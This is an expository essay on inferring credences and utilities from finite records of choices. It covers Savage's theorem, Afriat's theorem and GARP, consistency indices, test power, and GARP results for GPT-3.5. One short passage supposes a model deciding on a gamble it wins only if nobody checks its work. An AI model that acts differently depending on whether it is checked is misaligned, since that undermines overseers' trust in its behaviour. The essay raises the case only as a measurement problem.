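# What finitely many choices reveal about credence and utility

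## Choices, credences and utilities

Decision theory explains a choice by what the agent believes and what the agent wants. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have also tried to infer an agent's beliefs and wants from its choices. However, a single choice can nearly always be explained by more than one combination of beliefs and wants.

Suppose an agent can pay $10 for a bet that gives it a concert ticket if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The agent declines. We can't tell from the refusal alone whether the agent thinks rain is unlikely, or expects rain but cares so little for concerts that it wouldn't pay $10 even for a good chance of going to one.

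The usual terms for analysing such a case follow Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). A *state* is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world might be, about which the agent is uncertain. Here the states are rain and no rain. An *outcome* is what happens to the agent in the end. An *act* is an option that yields a specified outcome in each state, so a small table can describe the whole decision.

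| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | ticket, $10 poorer | no ticket, $10 poorer |
| Decline | keeps the $10 | keeps the $10 |

The agent's *credence* in a state is its degree of belief that the state is actual, expressed as a probability. Its *utility* for an outcome is a number representing how much it values that outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the agent's credence in the state times its utility for the outcome the act yields in that state. According to the standard theory, the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.

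The refusal reveals little about the agent's credence and utilities. Give utility 0 to losing $10 for nothing, utility 1 to keeping the $10, and utility *v* to having the ticket and being $10 poorer. If *p* is the agent's credence in rain, taking the bet has expected utility *pv* and declining has expected utility 1, so the refusal makes sense whenever *pv* is no greater than 1. An agent with *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 5 thinks rain unlikely but would love to go to the concert, and its expected utility from the bet is 0.5. The bet has expected utility 0.88 for an agent with *p* = 0.8 and *v* = 1.1, who thinks rain likely but barely prefers the ticket to the money. Both should decline, as should infinitely many agents with values in between.

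### What a representation theorem delivers

More choices ought to help, and a *representation theorem* shows how much they could help in principle. It gives conditions on an agent's preferences under which some set of numbers reproduces those preferences exactly. In Savage's theorem, if an agent's preference ordering over acts meets his conditions, there are credence and utility functions such that the agent always ranks acts by their expected utility.

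The theorem also shows that the credence function is unique, and that the utility function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5, but both scales represent the same preferences.

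A person's preferences can reveal which of two events they think is more likely, if they choose which event to stake the same prize on. Savage imagines a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. The experimenters offer him a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and they promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that his breakfast doesn't depend on the outcome. If he picks the brown egg, he presumably thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. This inference doesn't depend on how much he likes dollars, as long as he likes them.

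That yields a comparison between two events. Getting from comparisons to an exact number takes a great deal more, and Savage's conditions supply it. The agent must rank every pair of acts, and rank them transitively. Where two acts yield the same outcome in some states, what they yield there must make no difference to how the agent ranks them. Its ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state is actual, and the size of a prize must not affect which event it would rather stake the prize on. It must prefer at least one act to another. The sixth condition concerns how finely the states divide: whenever the agent prefers one act to another, some division of the states into finitely many pieces must exist, with each piece so improbable that changing what either act yields there, to any outcome at all, leaves the preference standing. (Savage adds a seventh condition to deal with acts that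 have infinitely many possible outcomes.)

The first and sixth conditions require far more than anyone can observe. The acts in "every pair of acts" include every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even those no one could carry out. The encyclopedia's example is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

The sixth condition requires infinitely many states, which allow an agent's preferences to fix its credences exactly. For example, ten tosses of a coin can come out in 1,024 different sequences. Suppose an agent considers them all equally likely and can stake a prize either on rain or on some list of those sequences. If it prefers rain to a list of 307 sequences, but prefers a list of 308 to rain, its credence in rain lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. Twenty tosses would give a much narrower interval, but no finite number would narrow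 it to a point. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that close variants of the theorem need only finitely many states, but typically require a rich supply of outcomes instead.

In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, the philosophers Davidson and Suppes (1956) accepted that theories like Savage's might serve as standards of rationality. But they objected that measuring anything with these theories requires infinitely many choices, and "no one can ever compare an infinite list of alternatives." They offered a finite theory instead.

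Even someone who had the complete ordering would need to assume that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in every state, to infer an agent's credences. If the concert in the example is outdoors, the ticket is worth less in the rain, and an agent may be reluctant to bet on rain for that reason rather than because it thinks rain is unlikely. Baccelli shows that if utility can vary with the state, many other credence functions reproduce the same complete ordering, and that Savage's conditions do not rule them out. An agent's preferences might also satisfy every condition and still have little to do with its actual beliefs and desires, in which case the credences and utilities derived from them may not describe the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* attribute this objection to Zynda and to Meacham and Weisberg.

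### Fitting a finite record

In practice, an observer has a list of questions and answers. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) illustrates this with an experimenter, Alice, and a subject, Bob. Alice offers Bob a finite number of pairs of options, and he must choose exactly one option from each pair. She then looks for a preference compatible with his choices.

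A *record of choices* is a finite list of the options offered on each occasion and the option taken. A credence function and a utility function together *rationalize* the record if every option taken had at least as much expected utility as those refused. Where uncertainty plays no part, a utility function alone can rationalize the record. The *identified set* contains everything that rationalizes the record and satisfies the observer's assumptions. If it has only one member, up to harmless changes of scale, the observer has *point identification*. Savage's theorem guarantees point identification from the complete ordering, but a finite record usually doesn't provide it.

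After the agent declines the bet on rain, its identified set contains every combination of *p* and *v* for which *pv* ≤ 1. Suppose it then accepts the same bet on a coin, $10 for a concert ticket if the coin lands heads. If its credence in heads is one half, then *v*/2 must be at least 1, so *v* is at least 2. This rules out the explanation that the agent declined the first bet because it doesn't care for concerts. Since *pv* is still at most 1, its credence in rain can be anything from zero to one half.

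Three questions about a record like this one are easily confused. The most basic is whether any credences and utilities fit it. Some records contain contradictions that no credences and utilities could produce, and an observer who doesn't check for them may end up measuring something that doesn't exist. Afriat's theorem of 1967 is the classic answer to this question for a consumer's purchases.

If any pair fits the choices, the observer still has to work out all the pairs that do. An observer who stops searching at *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 5 has a pair that rationalizes both choices, and would report that the agent thinks rain unlikely. But *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 fits them equally well, so the choices don't support that report.

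The conclusion that *p* is at most one half depended on the assumption that the agent's credence in heads is one half, which neither choice revealed. Without that assumption, let *q* be the agent's credence in heads. The two choices then show that *pv* ≤ 1 ≤ *qv*, which implies only that the agent considers rain no likelier than heads. An agent with *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.95 and *v* = 1.08 would have made both choices. Such a high credence in heads would be unusual, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Almost all of the information about rain therefore came from the assumption. The assumption is quite reasonable for most agents, but an observer who reports the narrower range should say that it depends on it.

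### What forced choices hide

Alice's questions to Bob are *forced choices*, meaning he must pick exactly one option and cannot report indifference. If he values the two options equally, his answer still looks just like a preference. Chambers and colleagues call this partial observability. It is why the definition of rationalizing uses "at least as good" and not "better".

If an agent is indifferent among all outcomes, its utility function assigns them all the same number. All acts then have the same expected utility, whatever the agent's credences, so any act it chose was at least as good as those it refused. Total indifference therefore fits every record of forced choices, with any credences. Unless some assumption excludes total indifference, every record fits some combination of credences and utilities, and no record reveals anything about credence.

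Savage saw the difficulty and suggested adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one of the options. If the agent was indifferent, it should choose whichever option carries the bonus. He conceded that the test begs the question to some extent, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. The test also fails for an agent that is indifferent to everything, since that agent is indifferent to the bonus too.

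So ruling out an agent who is indifferent to everything requires an assumption from outside the record. Savage's fifth condition, that the agent prefers something to something else, is enough when the data is a complete ordering. He thought a person who "simply doesn't care" was imaginable but uninteresting. The condition is too weak for a finite record, because an agent could be indifferent among all the outcomes in the questions and care only about one that isn't in them. Chambers and colleagues use a stronger condition, *local strictness*: whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options very close to the two for which the preference is strict. A more modest assumption is often enough, such as that more money is better than less. The rain example relied on this assumption when it assigned 0 to losing $10 and 1 to keeping it.

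With an assumption of that kind, a record of choices can fail to fit any credences and utilities. Suppose the agent takes the bet on heads over keeping its $10, keeps its $10 over the bet on rain, and takes the bet on rain over the bet on heads. These choices form a cycle, but they still fit an agent that values all three options equally. Suppose instead that, in the last choice, the agent takes the bet on rain over the bet on heads with an extra dollar paid whatever happens. If an extra dollar always makes an option better, no credences and utilities fit all three choices.

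Forced choices can hide indecision as well as indifference. An agent may have no view about how two very different options compare, which is not the same as valuing them equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, and the agent must choose, then its preferences are automatically complete. Completeness is one of Savage's conditions, but here the question format guarantees it, so the answers are no evidence that the agent has a view about how every pair of options compares.

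### Why the problem arises for language models

A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, is in some ways easier to study than Bob. Savage worried that one real choice can interfere with the next. A hot man might prefer a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer, but once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, the experimenter can no longer offer him a plain choice between the other two. Savage credits W. Allen Wallis with one remedy, which is to have the man rank all three, draw two at random, and give him whichever of those he ranked higher. With a language model, a researcher can start a new conversation for each question. Each question also costs little, so a *battery*, a fixed or adaptive list of forced choices put to one agent, can contain many thousands of them.

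The questions are easy to ask partly because they are hypothetical, so the model doesn't have to be given a real concert ticket, for example. Savage discussed this method, in which the experimenter asks what a person would do in a situation instead of putting the person in it, and called it a compromise between economy and rigor when the aim is to describe behaviour.

No battery of questions is long enough to avoid this difficulty. With only ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion ways to assign outcomes to states, and so ten billion acts and about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs of acts. Asking about every pair would take some 1.6 million years at a million questions a second, and Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states. Like Alice, the researcher ends up with a finite record and a set of credences and utilities that fit it.

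Which member of the set is correct can matter a good deal. A model might turn down a gamble that it wins only if nobody checks its work, either because it thinks a check is likely or because it places little value on winning. If it learned that nobody was going to check, it would take the gamble in the first case but still refuse in the second.

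## Testing a record for any utility function

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and juice to water. A utility function that assigns 2 to tea, 1 to coffee, 1 to juice and 0 to water fits these preferences. If the person also prefers water to tea, no utility function fits, since tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than water, and water than tea.

Tea, coffee and water now form a *cycle*, a chain of preferences that leads from an option back to itself. A finite record of strict preferences fits some utility function exactly when it contains no cycle. No utility function fits a cycle, because each option in it would need a number higher than its own. If there is no cycle, we can build a utility function. We start from any option, move to one that the agent prefers to it, and keep going. We never return to an earlier option, so on a finite list we must reach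 an option to which the agent prefers no other. We give that option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the rest, using a lower number each time.

This procedure finds one utility function, but usually many others fit the record too. Juice could rank above tea, between tea and coffee, or below coffee, and the ranking would still fit the three original answers.

### Where strict preferences come from

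A person forced to choose between two options may be indifferent between them. A cycle of forced choices therefore contradicts every utility function only if at least one of the choices reflects a strict preference, and the observer needs some reason to think that one does.

*A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2014) compares two traditions that differ in how they establish that one option is strictly better than another. Richter's theorem (1966) assumes the observer sees every option the agent would have been content to take from each list, so any option left out is strictly worse. Afriat's theorem (1967) assumes the observer sees only one acceptable option each time, but also knows that some options are better than others for any agent, as more money is better than less.

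That knowledge lets us infer that someone strictly prefers what they chose even to some options that weren't on offer. In the rain example, choosing the bet on rain over the bet on heads plus a dollar revealed a strict preference for the bet on rain over the plain bet on heads. Nishimura and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works for choices from any kind of list. A record fits some preference ordering that respects the known rankings exactly when these inferences produce no cycle containing a strict preference.

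### Purchases at prices

Most of this theory concerns shopping. Suppose an agent buys rice and beans by weight. A *bundle* is a pair (kilos of rice, kilos of beans), and prices are listed in the same order. On occasion t, the agent faces prices pₜ and buys the bundle xₜ. At those prices, a bundle x would cost pₜ·x. For example, at prices (1, 2), the bundle (4, 1) costs 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6.

Buying xₜ *directly reveals* a preference for it over any bundle that would have cost no more, because the agent could have bought that bundle instead. If the other bundle would have cost less, the preference is strict, since the agent could have bought it and spent the change on more rice. Chains of these comparisons reveal preferences *indirectly*. If the agent buys x₁ when it could afford x₂, and x₂ when it could afford x₃, then x₁ is at least as good as x₃, even if x₃ was too expensive when the agent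 bought x₁.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences with a strict link. That is, if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from xₛ to xₜ, then xₛ must not have been strictly cheaper than xₜ when the agent bought xₜ.

The following table gives the cost of two bundles at two sets of prices.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
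| (1, 2) | 6 | 9 |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 |

In record (a), the agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each time it spends 6, and the other bundle would have cost 9. Neither purchase reveals how the agent ranks the two bundles, so the record satisfies GARP.

Record (b) swaps the purchases. The agent spends 9 on (1, 4) when it could have had (4, 1) for 6, and then spends 9 on (4, 1) when it could have had (1, 4) for 6. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other. The two preferences form a cycle, so no utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both.

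With three or more goods, a record can violate GARP even though no two purchases contradict each other. Suppose an agent buys one unit of a first good at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of a second at prices (3, 2, 1), and one unit of a third at prices (1, 3, 2). It spends 2 each time. It passes up the cheaper second good in the first purchase, the cheaper third good in the second, and the cheaper first good in the third, so the three purchases form a cycle. Rose showed in 1958 that checking pairs of purchases is enough when there are only two goods, a result that *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) discusses.

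A long record contains too many possible cycles to check one by one. An observer can instead find every pair of bundles that a chain connects, then check whether any pair also has a strict preference in the opposite direction. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of purchases, so a thousand purchases need around a billion elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

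GARP assumes that the agent could have used any money left over from a cheaper purchase. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with goods that come only in whole units. At prices (3, 2) the agent buys one unit of the first good, and at prices (2, 3) it buys one unit of the second. It buys the more expensive good both times, which violates GARP. But buying the cheaper good would have left only 1, which is too little to buy anything at either set of prices. An agent that values the two goods equally could therefore have made both purchases. The violation would be real if the agent could have spent the leftover money on something divisible. A researcher who gives an agent an imaginary budget should therefore check that unspent money is worth something to it.

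### Afriat's theorem

An agent that maximizes an increasing utility function must satisfy GARP. Afriat proved that satisfying GARP is also enough in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964; journal publication 1967). In Dziewulski and colleagues' version, the following four statements about a finite record of purchases are equivalent:

1. The record fits a preference ordering that is *locally non-satiated*, meaning that there is always a better bundle arbitrarily close to any given bundle.
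2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers Uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. The record fits a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing.

In the inequalities, Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is roughly how much utility one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more xₛ would have cost than xₜ, the bundle the agent bought. The utility of xₛ can exceed that of xₜ by at most this extra cost multiplied by λₜ. If xₛ would have been cheaper, its utility must be lower than that of xₜ by at least the saving multiplied by λₜ.

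Numbers that satisfy these inequalities give a utility for every bundle, including those the agent never bought:

U(x) = the smallest of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), over all purchases t.

Each purchase contributes one linear function of x, and U(x) is the lowest of their values. By the inequalities, no other function is lower at xₜ than the one from purchase t, so U(xₜ) = Uₜ. If the agent could have afforded x on occasion t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(x) is at most Uₜ. This means that no bundle the agent could afford had higher utility than xₜ. U is strictly increasing because all the prices and all the λₜ are positive. It is also *concave*, meaning that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities, because the minimum of several linear functions is always concave.

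For record (a) the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies them. The resulting utility function is the smaller of r + 2b − 6 and 2r + b − 6 for r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, and it makes the two bundles equally good. With the same λs, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 3 also work, and so do U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 0. For record (b) the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

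### Why the absence of cycles guarantees a solution

The hard part of the theorem is getting from GARP to the numbers. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives a simple argument for records without exact ties in cost. Such a record must contain a purchase for which every other observed bundle would have cost more at the prices of that purchase. Otherwise, every purchase would have a cheaper alternative among the observed bundles, and moving from each purchase to the purchase of its cheaper alternative would eventually repeat a bundle, which would violate GARP.

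The observer sets that purchase aside and assumes that the inequalities for the remaining purchases have a solution. The observer then restores the purchase and gives its bundle a utility low enough to satisfy every inequality that bounds that utility from above. The remaining inequalities limit how much better the other bundles can be than this one. Since those bundles would all have cost more on this occasion, a large enough λ satisfies these inequalities too. A record with one purchase has an obvious solution, so the observer can solve the whole record by adding purchases one at a time.

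If another bundle would have cost the same, its extra cost is zero, so multiplying it by a larger λ has no effect. Fostel and colleagues therefore lower some of the cost differences among the other purchases before solving for those purchases, and show that the altered numbers still satisfy GARP.

We can apply the procedure to a record from *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou 2016). The agent buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). On the last occasion it spends 5, and the other bundles would have cost 9 and 6, so we add (2, 1) last. We start by giving (4, 1) utility 0 and λ = 1. On the first occasion (2, 2) would have cost the same as (4, 1), so its utility can be at most 0, and we choose −1. On the second occasion (4, 1) would have cost 2 more than (2, 2), so the smallest λ that allows (4, 1) its higher utility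 is 1/2, and we give (2, 2) that value. On both occasions (2, 1) would have cost 2 less than the bundle the agent bought, so its utility can be at most −2. Giving it utility −2 and λ = 1 satisfies the remaining conditions.

Polisson and Renou's own method gives a different solution.

| Bundle bought | Utility and λ from the steps above | Utility and λ in Polisson and Renou |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0 and 1 | 3/4 and 1/8 |
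| (2, 2) | −1 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/4 |
| (2, 1) | −2 and 1 | 0 and 1/2 |

Both solutions rank the bundles in the same order. But the step from (2, 1) to (2, 2) is as big as the step from (2, 2) to (4, 1) in one solution and twice as big in the other, so changing the zero and unit cannot turn one solution into the other.

### What passing the test establishes

A record that satisfies GARP fits at least one utility function. The utilities and λs are by-products of the proof, and Fostel and colleagues caution against reading too much into them. If every observed bundle was too expensive whenever the agent bought a different one, as in record (a), then suitable numbers exist for *any* ranking of the bundles. The test also gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how badly a record fails or whether it could have failed at all.

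The observer learns only ordinal information, meaning which bundles are better but not by how much. Nishimura and colleagues show that an observer who assumes only that utility is continuous and increasing can recover exactly the indirectly revealed preferences. Machine learning researchers who use the theorem face the same limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents it as a way to reconstruct an agent's utility from its behaviour, and notes that any increasing transformation of the result would work equally well. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which uses the theorem to test choices for consistency without an answer key, points out that many utility functions may fit the same finite record.

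The first and fourth statements of the theorem are equivalent, so if a finite record of purchases fits any reasonable utility function, it also fits a concave one. Such a record therefore can't show that the agent's real utility function isn't concave, even when it isn't. For example, an agent whose utility is r × b × (the larger of r and b) makes exactly the purchases in record (a). Its utility is 16 for both (4, 1) and (1, 4) but only 15.625 for (2.5, 2.5), the bundle halfway between them, so the agent prefers either lopsided bundle to the balanced one.

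The agent's purchases will never reveal this. At any prices, the cost of (2.5, 2.5) is halfway between the costs of (4, 1) and (1, 4), so whenever the agent can afford the balanced bundle, it can also afford one of the others, and it buys something it likes better. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1950 that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness", a line Polisson and Renou quote. They also explain how a concave function can still fit the record. Only the order of the bundles matters, not the gaps between their utilities, so the observer can always shrink the gaps at the top enough for the function to flatten as it rises. Expected utility theory fixes the relative sizes of the gaps, which makes concavity testable.

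Forced choices between pairs of bundles can reveal that an agent dislikes mixtures. If the agent strictly prefers both (4, 1) and (1, 4) to (2.5, 2.5), no concave utility function fits. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a general test of whether a record fits *convex* preferences, under which a mixture is never worse than the worst option in it. A concave utility function always represents convex preferences, so a record that fails this test also refutes concavity. When finitely many options are known to be strictly better than something, their algorithm needs no more checks than there are such options. They also show that convexity can have testable consequences for purchases if prices are nonlinear, meaning that the price per kilo depends on how much the agent buys.

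The observer's inability to rule out a concave utility function also depends on the record being finite. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proved that GARP is still sufficient for some increasing utility function when a record contains infinitely many purchases, but constructed infinite records that satisfy GARP and that no concave function fits. Reny's theorem also implies that if an agent's purchases across all possible prices and budgets don't fit any utility function, some finite set of those purchases violates GARP. In principle, an observer could therefore detect the inconsistency with finitely many tests, but may not know which prices and budgets to test.

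### Bounds on an indifference curve

An *indifference curve* joins the bundles that an agent values as much as a given bundle. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, used GARP to set bounds on such curves without assuming a particular formula for utility. The curve lies between the bundles that must be better than the given one and those that must be worse.

The curve through (4, 1) in record (a), with rice on the horizontal axis and beans on the vertical, lies between two bounds. The outer bound is the agent's budget line, which runs from 3 kilos of beans and no rice, through (4, 1), to 6 kilos of rice and no beans. The agent could have afforded everything below this line, so the curve can't go below it. The inner bound is a right angle with its corner at (4, 1) and sides running straight up and straight to the right. Everything inside the angle contains more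 food than (4, 1).

The curve passes through the corner and can otherwise run anywhere in the two wedges between the bounds. The upper left wedge contains (1, 4). The agent prefers (4, 1) if the curve passes above (1, 4), and prefers (1, 4) if it passes below.

An observer can say more about the curve through (2, 2). The agent never bought this bundle, but it would have cost 6 on both occasions, so both purchased bundles are at least as good as (2, 2). If the agent's preferences are convex, any mixture of either bundle with (2, 2) is also at least as good as (2, 2). The inner bound now comes straight down to (1, 4), slopes to (2, 2) and then to (4, 1), and continues horizontally to the right.

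Varian's method derives the outer bound from the prices at which the agent could have bought (2, 2) without violating GARP. Rice must cost at least half as much as beans and at most twice as much, because otherwise (4, 1) or (1, 4) would have been strictly cheaper than (2, 2). Any bundle that costs less than (2, 2) at all these prices must be worse, so the outer bound runs from 3 kilos of beans and no rice, through (2, 2), to 3 kilos of rice and no beans.

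Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences*, noticed that this method relies on an unstated assumption that preferences are convex. It requires that an agent would buy any given bundle at some prices, which is false for an agent that dislikes mixtures. In one of their examples, an investor divides its wealth between payments in two equally probable states. Given two of its purchases, Varian's bounds imply that the investor prefers a safe portfolio paying 1.39 in either state to a risky one paying 0.39 in one state and about 1.81 in the other. But the investor prefers the risky portfolio because it enjoys the chance of a big win.

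Halevy and colleagues propose bounds that require only the assumption that more is better. For the curve through (2, 2), the set of bundles known to be at least as good shrinks to those with at least as much of both goods as (2, 2), (4, 1) or (1, 4), and the set known to be worse shrinks to those with less food than (2, 2). The bounds for the curve through (4, 1) don't change, because the agent bought that bundle and the inner bound there didn't rely on mixtures. The new bounds are looser, but an observer who has no independent reason to assume convexity should prefer them. Afriat's theorem doesn't provide such a reason, because the concave function it supplies would exist whether or not the agent liked mixtures.

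### Why the test reveals nothing about credence

None of these tests uses the agent's beliefs. An observer can apply GARP to bets by treating a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it stays dry as two goods, but passing then shows only that the agent ranks bets in some consistent order. Dziewulski and colleagues describe an agent that faces two equally likely states, where a payoff of 1 costs 2 in the first state and 1 in the second. The agent buys a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second. For the same money, it could have bought a bet that pays 2 in the second state and nothing in the first, doubling the prize at the same probability. The record still satisfies GARP because a single purchase always does.

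Even a utility function that fits the record perfectly doesn't separate the agent's credences from its utilities. Suppose that (4, 1) in record (a) pays $4 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't, and that (1, 4) pays the reverse. The function √r + √b fits both purchases, where r is now the payment in rain and b the payment in dry weather. It could describe an agent that considers rain and dry weather equally likely and values money by its square root in both, or an agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain that values any sum of money only a ninth as much when it rains. For the second agent, the rain payment has a weight of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, which equals its credence in dry weather, so the two payments again count equally.

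An agent can also fail the test because its credences have changed. Given the bets in record (b), an agent that thinks rain unlikely might sensibly buy the bet that pays $4 in dry weather, even though dry weather is the more expensive state to insure. If it then hears a storm forecast, it might as sensibly buy the bet that pays $4 in rain, even though rain is now the more expensive state. Together the two purchases violate GARP, but the agent may have wanted the same things throughout.

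## How far a record departs from consistency, and whether the test could have failed

A shopper fails GARP whether they overpaid by a cent once or regularly waste half their money. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) note in *Ever since Ellsberg* that detailed records of individual choices almost always contain some violations, so researchers usually measure how serious the violations are. A pass needs scrutiny too, because some sets of choice problems are so easy that an agent choosing at random would nearly always pass.

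### Measuring the violations

The most common measure is the *critical cost efficiency index*, which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. The observer picks a share e between 0 and 1 and assumes that a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost no more than e times what the agent spent. When e is 1, this is the ordinary test. Lowering e discards revealed preferences, starting with those over bundles that cost nearly as much as the one bought. The index is the largest e at which no violation is left.

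In record (b), the agent bought (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 1) at prices (2, 1). It spent 9 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 6. If e is 0.9, each purchase reveals a preference over bundles that cost up to 8.1, so the two purchases still contradict each other. The contradiction lasts until 9e falls to 6, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67.

If a record has an index of 0.95, some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every bundle that would have been more than 5% cheaper. The agent may still have wasted more than 5% of its money, because a cycle disappears as soon as its weakest link is removed, so the index can be high even when one of the mistakes in the cycle is large. Suppose that in record (c) the agent again spends 9 on (1, 4) at prices (1, 2), but then spends 6.25 on (2.5, 1.25) at prices (2, 1). On the first occasion, the bundle it later bought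 would have cost only 5. On the second, (1, 4) would have cost 6, a saving of 4%. Any e below 0.96 removes the second link and therefore the cycle, so the index is 0.96.

Houtman and Maks proposed counting the choices in the largest consistent subset of the record. This number is easy to interpret, but it treats trivial and serious contradictions alike, and finding the subset can take impractically long for a large record. The *money pump index* of Echenique, Lee and Shum measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In record (b), the trader could buy each bundle for 6 when the agent passed it up and sell it to the agent for 9 on the other occasion. The profit is 6 on total spending of 18.

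| | Record (b) | Record (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cost efficiency index | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Largest consistent subset | 1 of 2 purchases | 1 of 2 purchases |
| Money pump, as a share of spending | 33% | 28% |

The money pump index picks up the large mistake in record (c), but *Revealed Rationality* points out that the index can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. The same paper describes a flaw in the critical cost efficiency index, which can equal 1 even though the record violates GARP. This happens when a link in the cycle is an exact tie in cost, because the slightest reduction in e breaks that link. Drawing prices at random makes such ties almost impossible if the agent spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and budget of that occasion. A language model that can see its earlier answers in the same conversation may not meet the last condition.

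### Whether a random chooser would pass

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing real agents with simulated agents that pick a random point on each budget line. The share of simulated agents that violate GARP is the *power* of the test.

The two budgets in record (b) make a weak test, because a random chooser would pass it eight times in nine. The budget lines cross at (3, 3), and an agent contradicts itself only if it buys less than 3 kilos of rice out of a possible 9 on the first occasion and less than 3 kilos of beans out of a possible 9 on the second. A random chooser does each with probability 1/3, and both with probability 1/9.

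If the budget lines don't cross, every agent passes the consistency test. Suppose an agent has 6 to spend at prices (1, 2) and then 15 to spend at prices (2, 1). With the second budget, it could afford any bundle it could have bought with the first. But any bundle that uses up the 15 would have cost at least 7.5 at the first prices, which is more than the 6 it had. Its choices can therefore only reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first, so they can't contradict each other.

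A battery of forced choices has the same weakness if its pairs share no options. A cycle has to return to the option it started from, so even a thousand unrelated pairs, such as tea or coffee and trains or buses, can't produce one. Asking about all 45 pairs of ten options is a much stricter test. If we treat every choice as a strict preference, only about one random chooser in ten million avoids a cycle.

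Adding goods can also weaken a test. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that if the number of budgets stays fixed while the number of goods grows, the probability that a random chooser satisfies GARP approaches one. To violate GARP, an agent has to favour the goods that are relatively expensive on each occasion, and a random chooser that spreads its money over hundreds of goods rarely favours any group of them strongly enough. *Revealed Rationality* suggests that GARP may be more demanding for language models in settings with more than the usual two goods, but the number of budgets would have to increase too.

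Reinhard Selten's measure of *predictive success* is the share of real agents that pass minus the share of random choosers that pass. If everyone passes, random choosers included, predictive success is zero. With the budgets from record (b), a group of perfectly consistent agents would score only 1/9.

### GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first GARP tests on a language model. The model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which far more capable models have since replaced. In each task, it was told how much of each of two goods a point would buy, and it divided 100 points between them. The researchers drew these rates at random for 25 tasks, calculated one index from the 25 answers, and repeated the process 100 times.

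They did this in four domains, each with a pair of goods: two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They also recruited 347 people in the United States and assigned them to the same tasks or to one of two variants.

| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
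| Model runs without a violation, of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| Average index, model | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Average index, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Predictive success, model | 94.9% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Predictive success, people | 60.8% | 79.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| Redrawn records that violate GARP, model | 7.9% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 8.5% |
| Redrawn records that violate GARP, people | 95.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

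The test could easily have failed, since 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP. But random choosers still had an average index of about 0.72, inferred from how far the model's scores exceeded theirs. An index of 0.8 on these budgets would therefore be a poor result.

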